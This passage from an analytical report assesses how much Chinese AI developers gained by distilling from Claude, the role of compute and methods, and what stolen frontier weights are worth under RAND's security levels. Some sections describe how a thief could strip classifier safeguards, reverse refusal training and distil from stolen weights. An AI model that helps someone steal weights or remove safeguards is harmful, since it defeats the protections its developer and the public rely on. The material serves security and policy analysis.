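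General test scores are better evidence of how large the effect is. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial estimate puts K3 exactly on the index's trend for Chinese models. If Fable's text had given K3 an unusual boost, K3 should be above that trend. Earlier distillation may have raised the trend itself, so this comparison can't measure the total effect. Mowshowitz concludes that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but far from all of it, and he gives more weight to the model's size.

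### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, estimated the number of tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and counted only Moonshot and MiniMax, since DeepSeek's share was so small:

16.4 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 164 billion tokens

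16.4 million exchanges × 25,000 tokens = 410 billion tokens

Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 7.5 to 20 times the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model he helped build, which had 20 billion tokens. He thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be very reasonable, and that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

It would also be fairly cheap. The current list price of Claude Opus 5.5 is $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. At those prices, 150 billion tokens would cost $600,000 if Claude only read them, and 400 billion would cost $8 million if Claude wrote them all. If Claude read half the tokens and wrote the other half, the cost would be $1.8 million to $4.8 million. The developers used older models at different prices, and the advisory alleges that they saved money by buying premium subscriptions in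 bulk and sharing them.

This estimate depends most on the assumed length of an exchange, and Anthropic has not published a figure. In multi-step work, a program usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000, or 10,500 per exchange. That average is near the bottom of Lambert's range, but the finished conversation contains only 20,000 distinct tokens, or 1,000 per exchange. If all 16.4 million exchanges followed this pattern, they would yield 16.4 billion tokens of usable text, slightly less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

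The advisory's wording, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", also fits 1,000 tokens per exchange better than 10,000, although the agencies may not have meant it so precisely. Some requests were for Claude to give only a grade, which adds very little text. However, Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected on its own models.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses Lambert's estimate to argue that the campaigns were important. It claims that the extracted text, even divided among the three developers, would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. This claim is too strong. Under Lambert's assumptions, MiniMax collected 20 to 51 times as much as R1's set and Moonshot 5 to 13 times as much, but DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75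 billion tokens, less than R1's set.

### What the effort implies

CNAS infers that distillation works well from the effort Chinese developers put into it. These are skilled companies in a very competitive market, and they built or rented elaborate systems to access American models. CNAS argues that this would have been "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation had not worked. The report adds that Chinese engineers have described a dependence on such shortcuts, and that China has fewer companies supplying expert-written data and training environments.

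The inference shows only that the developers expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Because the costs were low, the benefits need not have been large. CNAS puts a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer already spending that much might reasonably spend another $5 million for a modest improvement. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Moonshot would distil from Claude even if it helped only a little. The developers also risked sanctions and bad publicity, so they probably expected more than a trivial gain, but this is still weak evidence that distillation was the core of their work.

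The effect of distillation also depends on what the developers would have done without it. American companies pay mathematicians, programmers and other experts to write worked solutions. Chinese developers could do the same, generate data with their own models, or use open-weight models as teachers. These options may be slower or more expensive, so part of what a developer gains from distillation is time and money saved on abilities it could have acquired anyway.

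Several writers who support action against the campaigns make fairly moderate claims about their effect. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of Chinese models' performance than many in Washington believe, and that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without ending it. At the start of his article, Cheung calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, but in the conclusion he calls it "not decisive".

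Fudan University's article takes China's side, but it concedes that US restrictions may create a short-term shortage of high-quality synthetic data. Its main argument, that a developer cannot copy architecture or efficient inference from a model's answers, is largely right. DeepSeek's attention designs, for example, reduce the cost of running its models, and nobody could learn how to build them from Claude's text. The argument does not show how much of the models' skill in reasoning and coding came from distillation.

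### Why reinforcement learning limits copying

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the compute in this phase goes into generating attempts at tasks, and the model in training has to generate them itself, so a developer cannot buy them from Anthropic.

Such training is on-policy, while a teacher's solution may contain steps that the student would almost never have taken. In principle, an engineer can correct for this by weighting the solution by how likely the student was to write it, relative to the teacher:

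weight = p_S(solution) ÷ p_T(solution)

If the student's probability for every token is 90 percent of the teacher's, the weight on a 1,000-token solution is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, so training on that solution has no practical effect. Without the weight, this is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student imitates the teacher. Engineers can set a minimum weight so that some of the teacher's text still affects training, but the correction is then no longer exact.

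DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without a teacher model. It trained R1-Zero from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on worked examples. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent during training. R1, which was given some worked examples before reinforcement learning, reached 79.8 percent. The examples were useful because R1-Zero's reasoning was harder to read and sometimes mixed languages, but most of the improvement in mathematics came without them.

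The base model, V3, may already have learned from American models. Its pre-training text came largely from the web, which by 2024 contained many answers written by ChatGPT, and the advisory alleges that DeepSeek also distilled data for V3. However, GPT-4o's answers are unlikely to have contained the skill that R1-Zero later showed, since GPT-4o scored only around 10 percent on the same AIME.

A more serious objection is that although R1-Zero shows a developer can do without a teacher model for mathematics, this may not hold for all the work that later models do. R1-Zero dates from January 2025 and did best on problems whose answers a program can check. Much of the alleged distillation since then was aimed at long coding tasks and tool use, where success is rarer and harder to grade.

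### How a teacher still helps

Distilled text can make reinforcement learning more productive even if it cannot replace it. CNAS points out that a model can solve more of its training problems after fine-tuning on good solutions, and so has more successes to learn from. The gain can be large. Suppose a model attempts each task eight times and succeeds 1 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success is:

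1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 8 percent

On the other 92 percent of tasks, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 20 percent, the chance of at least one success per task rises to 83 percent. The same compute then produces useful training on almost eleven times as many tasks.

Without a teacher model, a developer could start with easier tasks, or sample many more attempts and fine-tune the model on the few that succeed, but both take more compute. A teacher saves much less compute if the base model succeeds, say, 20 percent of the time before distillation.

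A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts at a task. Some tasks need a capable model to judge the result, and CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language while preserving every feature. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude graded attempts live during a training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have had a negligible effect on its next model.

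That may underestimate what a small number of grades can do. A developer can collect them in advance and use them to train its own reward model. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, each compared four times. At that rate, 150,000 exchanges would cover 37,500 pairs, more than half as many. Anthropic reports that some of the exchanges had other purposes, so the actual number of pairs was lower. Even so, counting tokens is a poor way to judge the value of grading, because a grade contains very little text.

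### The missing comparison

To measure the effect directly, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, keeping everything else the same. No one has published such a comparison for any of the accused developers' main models. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders lack the original base model, the developer's other training data and the distilled text, and that full-scale runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

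A fair test would need a third version of the model, trained on the data the developer would have used instead. Comparing distilled data with no data would exaggerate the benefit of distillation, because a developer without access to Claude would still do some post-training. The result would also apply only to one model at one time, since a teacher model that helps a weak base model start learning may do little for a stronger one a year later.

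Comparing finished models does not show how much distillation contributed. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science, mathematics and coding tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, since a developer can easily get solutions to coding problems from a teacher model. But Chinese developers may also have spent their limited resources on coding because customers pay for it.

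The developers are in the best position to measure how much distillation helped. They have the data and could train smaller models with and without it, which would at least show whether the benefit shrinks as the base model improves. But they have little reason to publish the results, since even a small effect would confirm that they had used the data, and a large one would also support the accusations.

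## What compute, experiments and know-how contribute

Whatever Chinese developers gained from distillation, they still needed compute for experiments, training runs and serving customers, and they had much less of it than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. If a lack of compute and know-how is holding developers back, a copy of a frontier model's weights would give a rival only a one-time benefit.

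### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion for serving customers and $5 billion for research and development. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $480 million, or 7 percent of the total. The rest of the research budget went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, but outsiders cannot tell how much went to each. The totals come from press reports of investor documents from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year.

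Two Chinese companies have since disclosed comparable spending. MiniMax and Z.AI went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported their research compute in the paperwork. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of training the companies' models:

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
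|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because one video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

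Training logs give more detail on two smaller projects. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million H100-hours for the Olmo 3 models, with 82 percent used for development and 18 percent for final runs. Generating synthetic data took another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips. Development used about two thirds of the total estimated electricity, and final runs and data generation used about a sixth each.

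The other project is Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that final runs used less than 4 percent of the project's compute. Developing Moshi's fairly conventional language model took about 6.5 times the compute of that model's final run, while the main speech model, which had a new design, took about 40 times the compute of its own final run.

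### Why experiments outweigh the final run

A large training run is expensive to repeat, so developers settle as many choices as they can beforehand. They train small models with different data mixtures, layers and settings, and check whether the choices that work best at one size still work best at the next. This kind of design and tuning took 71 percent of Moshi's compute, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent.

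Each additional training stage requires its own choices. Development accounted for 68.5 percent of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's pre-training and more than 91 percent in each post-training stage. Morrison and colleagues had earlier put the development share at about half for models whose compute went mainly to pre-training, and they attribute the rise to the extra stages.

A copy of the finished weights saves a developer from repeating the experiments behind that model. It also exposes the architecture and some of the methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. But it doesn't show which data mixtures failed, how the original developer designed the rewards, or whether the same choices would work in a model five times larger. Anyone who wants to build that larger model has to run new experiments or learn the results from someone who has.

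### What reinforcement learning needs besides a base model

The first requirement is a supply of tasks at the right difficulty. The model learns little from tasks it always or never solves, so the Olmo team tested its prompts in advance and discarded those the model solved too often. As the model improves, the developer has to add harder tasks, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5.

The developer also needs graders that rarely make mistakes. Suppose a model solves 1 percent of its tasks, and the grader wrongly passes 5 percent of failed attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are real solutions and about 50 are false passes, so training rewards five wrong attempts for every right one. If the model solved half its tasks, the same grader would produce only one false pass for every 20 real solutions. Reliable grading is therefore most valuable on the hard tasks that developers now care about.

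Finally, the model has to generate its own attempts, for the reasons given in the discussion of on-policy training. During post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, generating attempts used 87 percent of the energy. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and took about eight times as long to generate as the training step that followed. The chips that computed the weight changes spent about three quarters of their time waiting.

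This post-training took about 97,000 H100-hours, or $193,000 at the $2 hourly rent assumed earlier. That is far less than pre-training costs, but finding a recipe that worked cost much more than the post-training itself. Development took 91 to 93 percent of the chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 10 to 13 hours of trials for each hour of the final runs.

The tasks and graders are programs and data stored separately from the weights, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them. A strong model can help write new ones, but somebody still has to check that the tasks are solvable and the graders are right.

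### A laboratory with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered three ways a laboratory might make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

The laboratory could invent better methods faster than the leader. A shortage of compute gives it a reason to try, and DeepSeek did develop a more compact form of attention and a method of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some ideas, including the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Richer companies can also hire better researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch adds that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, but concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute.

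Copying the leader's methods is easier than inventing new ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information about it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower has to work out which ideas matter and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader makes further progress. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes its weights and methods.

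If copying spared followers most of their experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.AI does not. Denain and Wu rightly consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The third way is to train on the leader's outputs. Of the three, only this clearly helps the follower more than the leader, but Epoch expects it to narrow a tenfold gap, not close it. Epoch doubts that all three together would be enough, but acknowledges that its evidence is limited.

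The best counterexample is DeepSeek's R1, which was competitive with o1 on several tests although it apparently took a tenth of the compute to train. Epoch itself estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. But R1 came a few months after o1, when reasoning methods were new and improving fast.

Chinese models have also stayed fairly close to American ones for years, which seems to contradict the idea that compute decides the race. A rough calculation shows why it may not. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have added about threefold. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about 15-fold a year. A laboratory with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would trail by:

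log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

A follower can therefore stay within a year of the leader and never overtake it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on its combined cyber tests, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that lag corresponds to a four- to fivefold shortfall. If Z.AI had a tenth of the leader's compute or less, it made up at least a factor of two by other means. But cyber tests cover only one kind of skill, and Z.AI may have bought a lot more compute since it went public.

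### How much methods explain

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give compute even more of the credit in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a statistical study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Even within one company, the most efficient models made about 41 times better use of their compute than the least efficient.

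The frontier result relies on outsiders' guesses about closed models, and at least one guess looks too high. The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the speed assumed earlier, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, at most a seventh of the study's figure.

If Epoch's range is right, the compute behind the best model grew 160- to 720-fold over the period, rather than almost 5,000-fold. That is still far more than the 7.5-fold gain the study finds from methods shared across the industry. But it would also mean that OpenAI got more out of each unit of compute than the study estimates. Mertens and colleagues reached similar conclusions after removing the outside guesses, although this also removed the largest closed models. They also left out reasoning models, so their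 result provides little evidence about the methods that have mattered most since.

### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

RAND's 2026 study calls a developer's unpublished methods "algorithmic insights". The term covers the training methods described earlier, as well as ways to run finished models more cheaply or get better answers from them. It excludes weights and raw data.

A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and its owner can keep every copy on guarded servers. RAND's framework for protecting weights requires this from its second level upward. The same rule would not work for methods, because engineers need them in code and documents on their own machines. Methods can leak through job changes and talks, and a competitor may also learn something useful from a glimpse of a screen or the behaviour of the released model. For example,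 OpenAI's sale of a reasoning model revealed that such models were possible.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such methods, including six that they added specifically for this purpose, such as questioning former employees and looking over someone's shoulder. They then define five security levels, each of which builds on the previous one:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
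|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Monitoring software on important machines |
| 2 | Lone professionals with up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies, with up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
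| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states, with up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, nobody with access to more than one top compartment |

Compartments, which limit each person to part of the secret, are the main defence, but they make research harder because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The first two levels are ordinary good practice, but the top two would change how a company works and might require government help. The levels are based on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the lost productivity.

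### Giving the laboratory one input at a time

Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of the leader's chips, and its methods are a third as efficient. Its best model then has a thirtieth of the effective compute of the leader's. Both developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods improve threefold. The laboratory now receives the leader's current weights, its current training methods, or ten times as many chips. The table shows its best model's effective compute as a fraction of the leader's:

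| What it receives | At once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/30 | 1/30 | 1/30 |
| Frontier weights | equal | 1/10 | about 1/26 |
| Training methods | 1/30 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Ten times the chips | 1/30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the laboratory's current model is 1 unit and the leader's is 30. A year later, the leader trains a model of 450 units, while the laboratory can train one of 15. If the stolen weights keep their full value, they add 30 units and bring the laboratory's total to 45. After another year, the leader is at 6,750 units and the laboratory is at 255, including the same 30 from the stolen weights. Methods and chips have no effect until the laboratory trains a new model, but the gain from them then lasts.

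Weights are the bottleneck for a laboratory that wants a frontier model immediately, but chips are the bottleneck for staying near the frontier. A laboratory that could steal every new model would match the leader after each theft, though with few chips it could serve far fewer customers. More chips would help it less if it lacked the engineers, data and graded tasks to use them.

The spending shares and growth rates behind this comparison come from company accounts, training logs and records of past models, with some estimates where companies publish nothing. The threefold lead in methods, the lasting value of stolen weights and the steady growth are assumptions. The lead in methods is the assumption most likely to change the result, because methods would be worth more than chips if that lead exceeded tenfold. The regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that OpenAI used compute about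 4.6 times as efficiently as DeepSeek, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. If the study overestimates OpenAI's compute, the true lead is larger.

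## What stolen frontier weights are worth and what securing them prevents

Stolen weights let a laboratory match the leader for a while, but customers can already pay to use most frontier models. The value of a theft therefore depends on what a thief can do that a paying customer cannot, and on how soon anyone can download an equally good model for free.

### What a thief can do that a customer cannot

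A model's owner can log or limit customers' requests, or close their accounts, because the requests go through the owner's servers. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks, but that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access.

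A thief who wants to run a model without limits or logs needs chips. Frontier developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. Holding it would take thirteen 80-gigabyte chips, or sixteen with room for the text being processed. At the rent assumed earlier, $2 an hour per chip, sixteen chips cost about $23,000 a month and can serve a small group of users. Selling the model to the public would take thousands of chips.

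The thief also needs the architecture. A weight file usually lists the tables of numbers and their sizes, which reveals much of the design. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that working out the rest could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the model was. But several participants expected that anyone able to steal the weights could steal part of the code too.

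Removing safeguards takes little more than running the model. Some safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. A thief who takes only the weights leaves these behind. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own report, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, but Fable's classifiers block more. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

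Other safeguards are refusal habits trained into the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily.

A thief who distills a stolen model can use its full probabilities, internal values and hidden chain of thought, and can have it score the student model's own text throughout training. If the stolen model uses 100 billion parameters per token, scoring 4 billion tokens takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 560 chip-hours, which costs roughly $1,100 at $2 per chip-hour. The thief still needs a good student model and has to pay to train it.

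Training the stolen weights further takes more hardware. Full fine-tuning requires 16 bytes per weight, so a trillion-weight model needs at least 200 chips, although LoRA needs far fewer. Reinforcement learning also requires tasks and graders. Converting the model's attention layers takes little compute by comparison and would let a thief with few chips run the model on long texts more efficiently, though with somewhat worse recall.

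### RAND's case for guarding weights first

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives two reasons for protecting weights before anything else. The first is that weights embody the investment in compute, data and methods behind the model. The second is that an attacker who has them needs only the architecture and enough compute to run the model. The report put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

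Weights are also easier to secure than architectures or training data. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so they are hard to copy unnoticed. Most staff can do their work without reading the weights directly, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that let staff use the model but make the weights hard to copy. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or from dealers who also sell it to others.

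RAND's practical argument is strong, but the argument about investment is weaker because the cost of making a model is a poor guide to how much a thief can gain from it. A cheap model may be enough for a thief who wants a weapon, while a company that wants to sell a chatbot may gain little from stealing an expensive one.

### Banerjee's doubts

In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee questions several of the supposed rewards of stealing weights. He argues that stolen weights reveal the architecture but little else about how to build better models. The exception is a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief could ask the model about them. A commenter doubted that current models were trained on such documents.

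Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. A country such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, its developer could release it and undercut the thief. The developer could also detect the theft by training its model to respond to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the thief's service.

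The thief could sell the weights themselves. Banerjee suggests that some governments might pay more than $100 million, but he isn't sure the weights would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

His point about research is sound, since finished weights do not reveal the results of the experiments behind them. But he counts only what a thief could learn by examining the model. A thief can also use the model to help train other models and do some of the research. The thief can often buy the same help through an ordinary account, so theft adds most when the owner does not sell access to the model or has banned the thief from buying it.

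### Who would gain most

A commercial rival has the chips and engineers to use a stolen model fully, but it would risk prosecution if it sold the model openly. It would be safer to train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, because a model with a separate base and architecture would contain none of the stolen weights. But if the stolen model is on public sale, the rival can already buy its text. Theft would add the output probabilities, the hidden reasoning and freedom from account bans, which are useful but probably not worth a serious crime to most companies that have other ways to get training data.

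A state intelligence service has much more to gain. It doesn't need to make a profit, so Banerjee's arguments about prices and resale hardly apply. It may also want to ask a model questions that would reveal its plans to an American company, and it can easily afford enough chips for its own analysts. If it passed the weights to a domestic developer with thousands of chips, the developer could also train them further. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A stolen frontier model would save a Chinese developer at most about that much time, unless the US has better unreleased models.

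A criminal group could rent sixteen chips to run a stolen model, and it would value one that never refuses. But it can get something similar legally. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The group would therefore gain only the ability that the stolen model has beyond the best free one. It could try to sell the weights, but Banerjee expects only countries competing to build advanced AI to buy them, and those countries have their own intelligence services.

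RAND's argument thus fits the state best and Banerjee's fits the company and the criminals, at least for models already on sale.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Closed frontier models had a short lead over free alternatives in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

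AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On simulated networks, which require a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

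The true lag may be longer. The post *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

All these figures measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, but a thief cares about how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5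 in April. Kimi K3 had not matched them when AISI and CAISI tested it. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

If the lag stays constant, a thief can estimate the remaining lead from the date of the theft:

months of lead = open-weight lag + months before release − months needed to get the model running

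For a theft after release, the middle term is negative. Suppose the thief needs one month to get the model running:

| When the thief takes the weights | Lead if open models trail by 4 months | Lead if they trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Four months before release | 7 months | 10 months |

Stolen weights can quickly lose their value. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, when Meta was giving it only to approved researchers. Four months later, Meta released the better Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

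A thief can do a lot of harm even with a short lead. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A thief who steals the model on the day of release takes away most of that time. Someone planning a single attack is also unaffected if the original developer has a better model a few months later.

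### Models that are not for sale

When a developer keeps a model to itself, every alternative to stealing the weights becomes less effective. Nobody can buy the text the model generates, so competitors cannot distil from it without breaking in, and open-weight developers may take longer to match it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2", which is more capable than Mythos 5 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and says that in late June the most powerful internal models were not available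 to the public at any price.

Banerjee considers speeding up AI research the best reason to steal a model's weights, if the model can do that. He imagines a future OpenAI model that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could get the same speedup and might overtake the leader.

The gain would be smaller if the country lacked chips. Suppose half of a laboratory's research time goes into work that the model does five times faster, and the other half into waiting for experiments to run. Research as a whole then speeds up by:

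1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.7 times

A year of research would take a little over seven months. That speedup would still be worth far more than a better chatbot, but it would not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

A few months' lead may become more important if AI research accelerates. *Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast in which the best internal model of June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times faster, and a model three months older makes it twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 times and 9 times. These numbers are very speculative and, according to the post, probably overstate the difference for outside groups, which mostly do other kinds of work. But if each new model brings a larger improvement than the last, being three months behind becomes a bigger disadvantage each year.

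A withheld model is also easier to guard. RAND notes that a developer has to keep a commercial model online at all times, which limits how far it can isolate the weights. A model used only internally can be kept on fewer machines that have no connection to the public service. Developers can therefore apply the strictest security to the models most worth stealing, although doing so would slow down the researchers who use them.

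### Five levels of security

RAND grades the security of weights by the same five classes of attacker that it later used for methods. Levels 1 and 2 should stop amateurs and lone professionals, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 should stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

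Leading laboratories appear to be at about level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, places frontier companies at that level. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

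In replies summarised in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security. OpenAI described model security as one of its main priorities and pointed to several layers of protection. Neither reply, as summarised, mentions a security level. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker notes that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops as well as in data centres, and that companies do not publish their security levels. Outsiders must therefore rely on anonymous sources and informed guesses.

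Anthropic has also become more cautious about what it promises. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's safety policy, the 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. One reason is RAND's judgement that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the government provide that help through a national programme to reach the top security level.

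If these estimates are right, current security should stop most criminals and disloyal employees, but not the states that have the most to gain. RAND's fourth class of attacker spends up to $10 million on an operation, but a government willing to pay Banerjee's $100 million for a model could reasonably spend far more than $10 million to steal it.

Level 5 is probably excessive for a model that will have a free equivalent in four months, unless the model could do serious harm in that time. It is much easier to justify for an unreleased model that speeds up research or has dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has.

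### The routes that weight security closes

Good weight security prevents outsiders from converting a model's architecture, and from training it further except through whatever fine-tuning service the owner offers. Distillation, the third way to derive a model, remains possible, but security limits what the distiller can learn from.

Securing weights does not prevent output distillation. Chinese developers collected their 16 million exchanges with Claude through accounts on Anthropic's own service, so level 5 security for the weights would not have prevented any of them.

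## Limits on outputs and accounts

A developer that sells a model's answers can still make them harder to use as training data. It can turn some customers away, watch for suspicious use, hide the model's reasoning, alter its answers, or keep the model off the market. Each of these measures also affects customers who have no interest in copying the model.

### Checks on who may open an account

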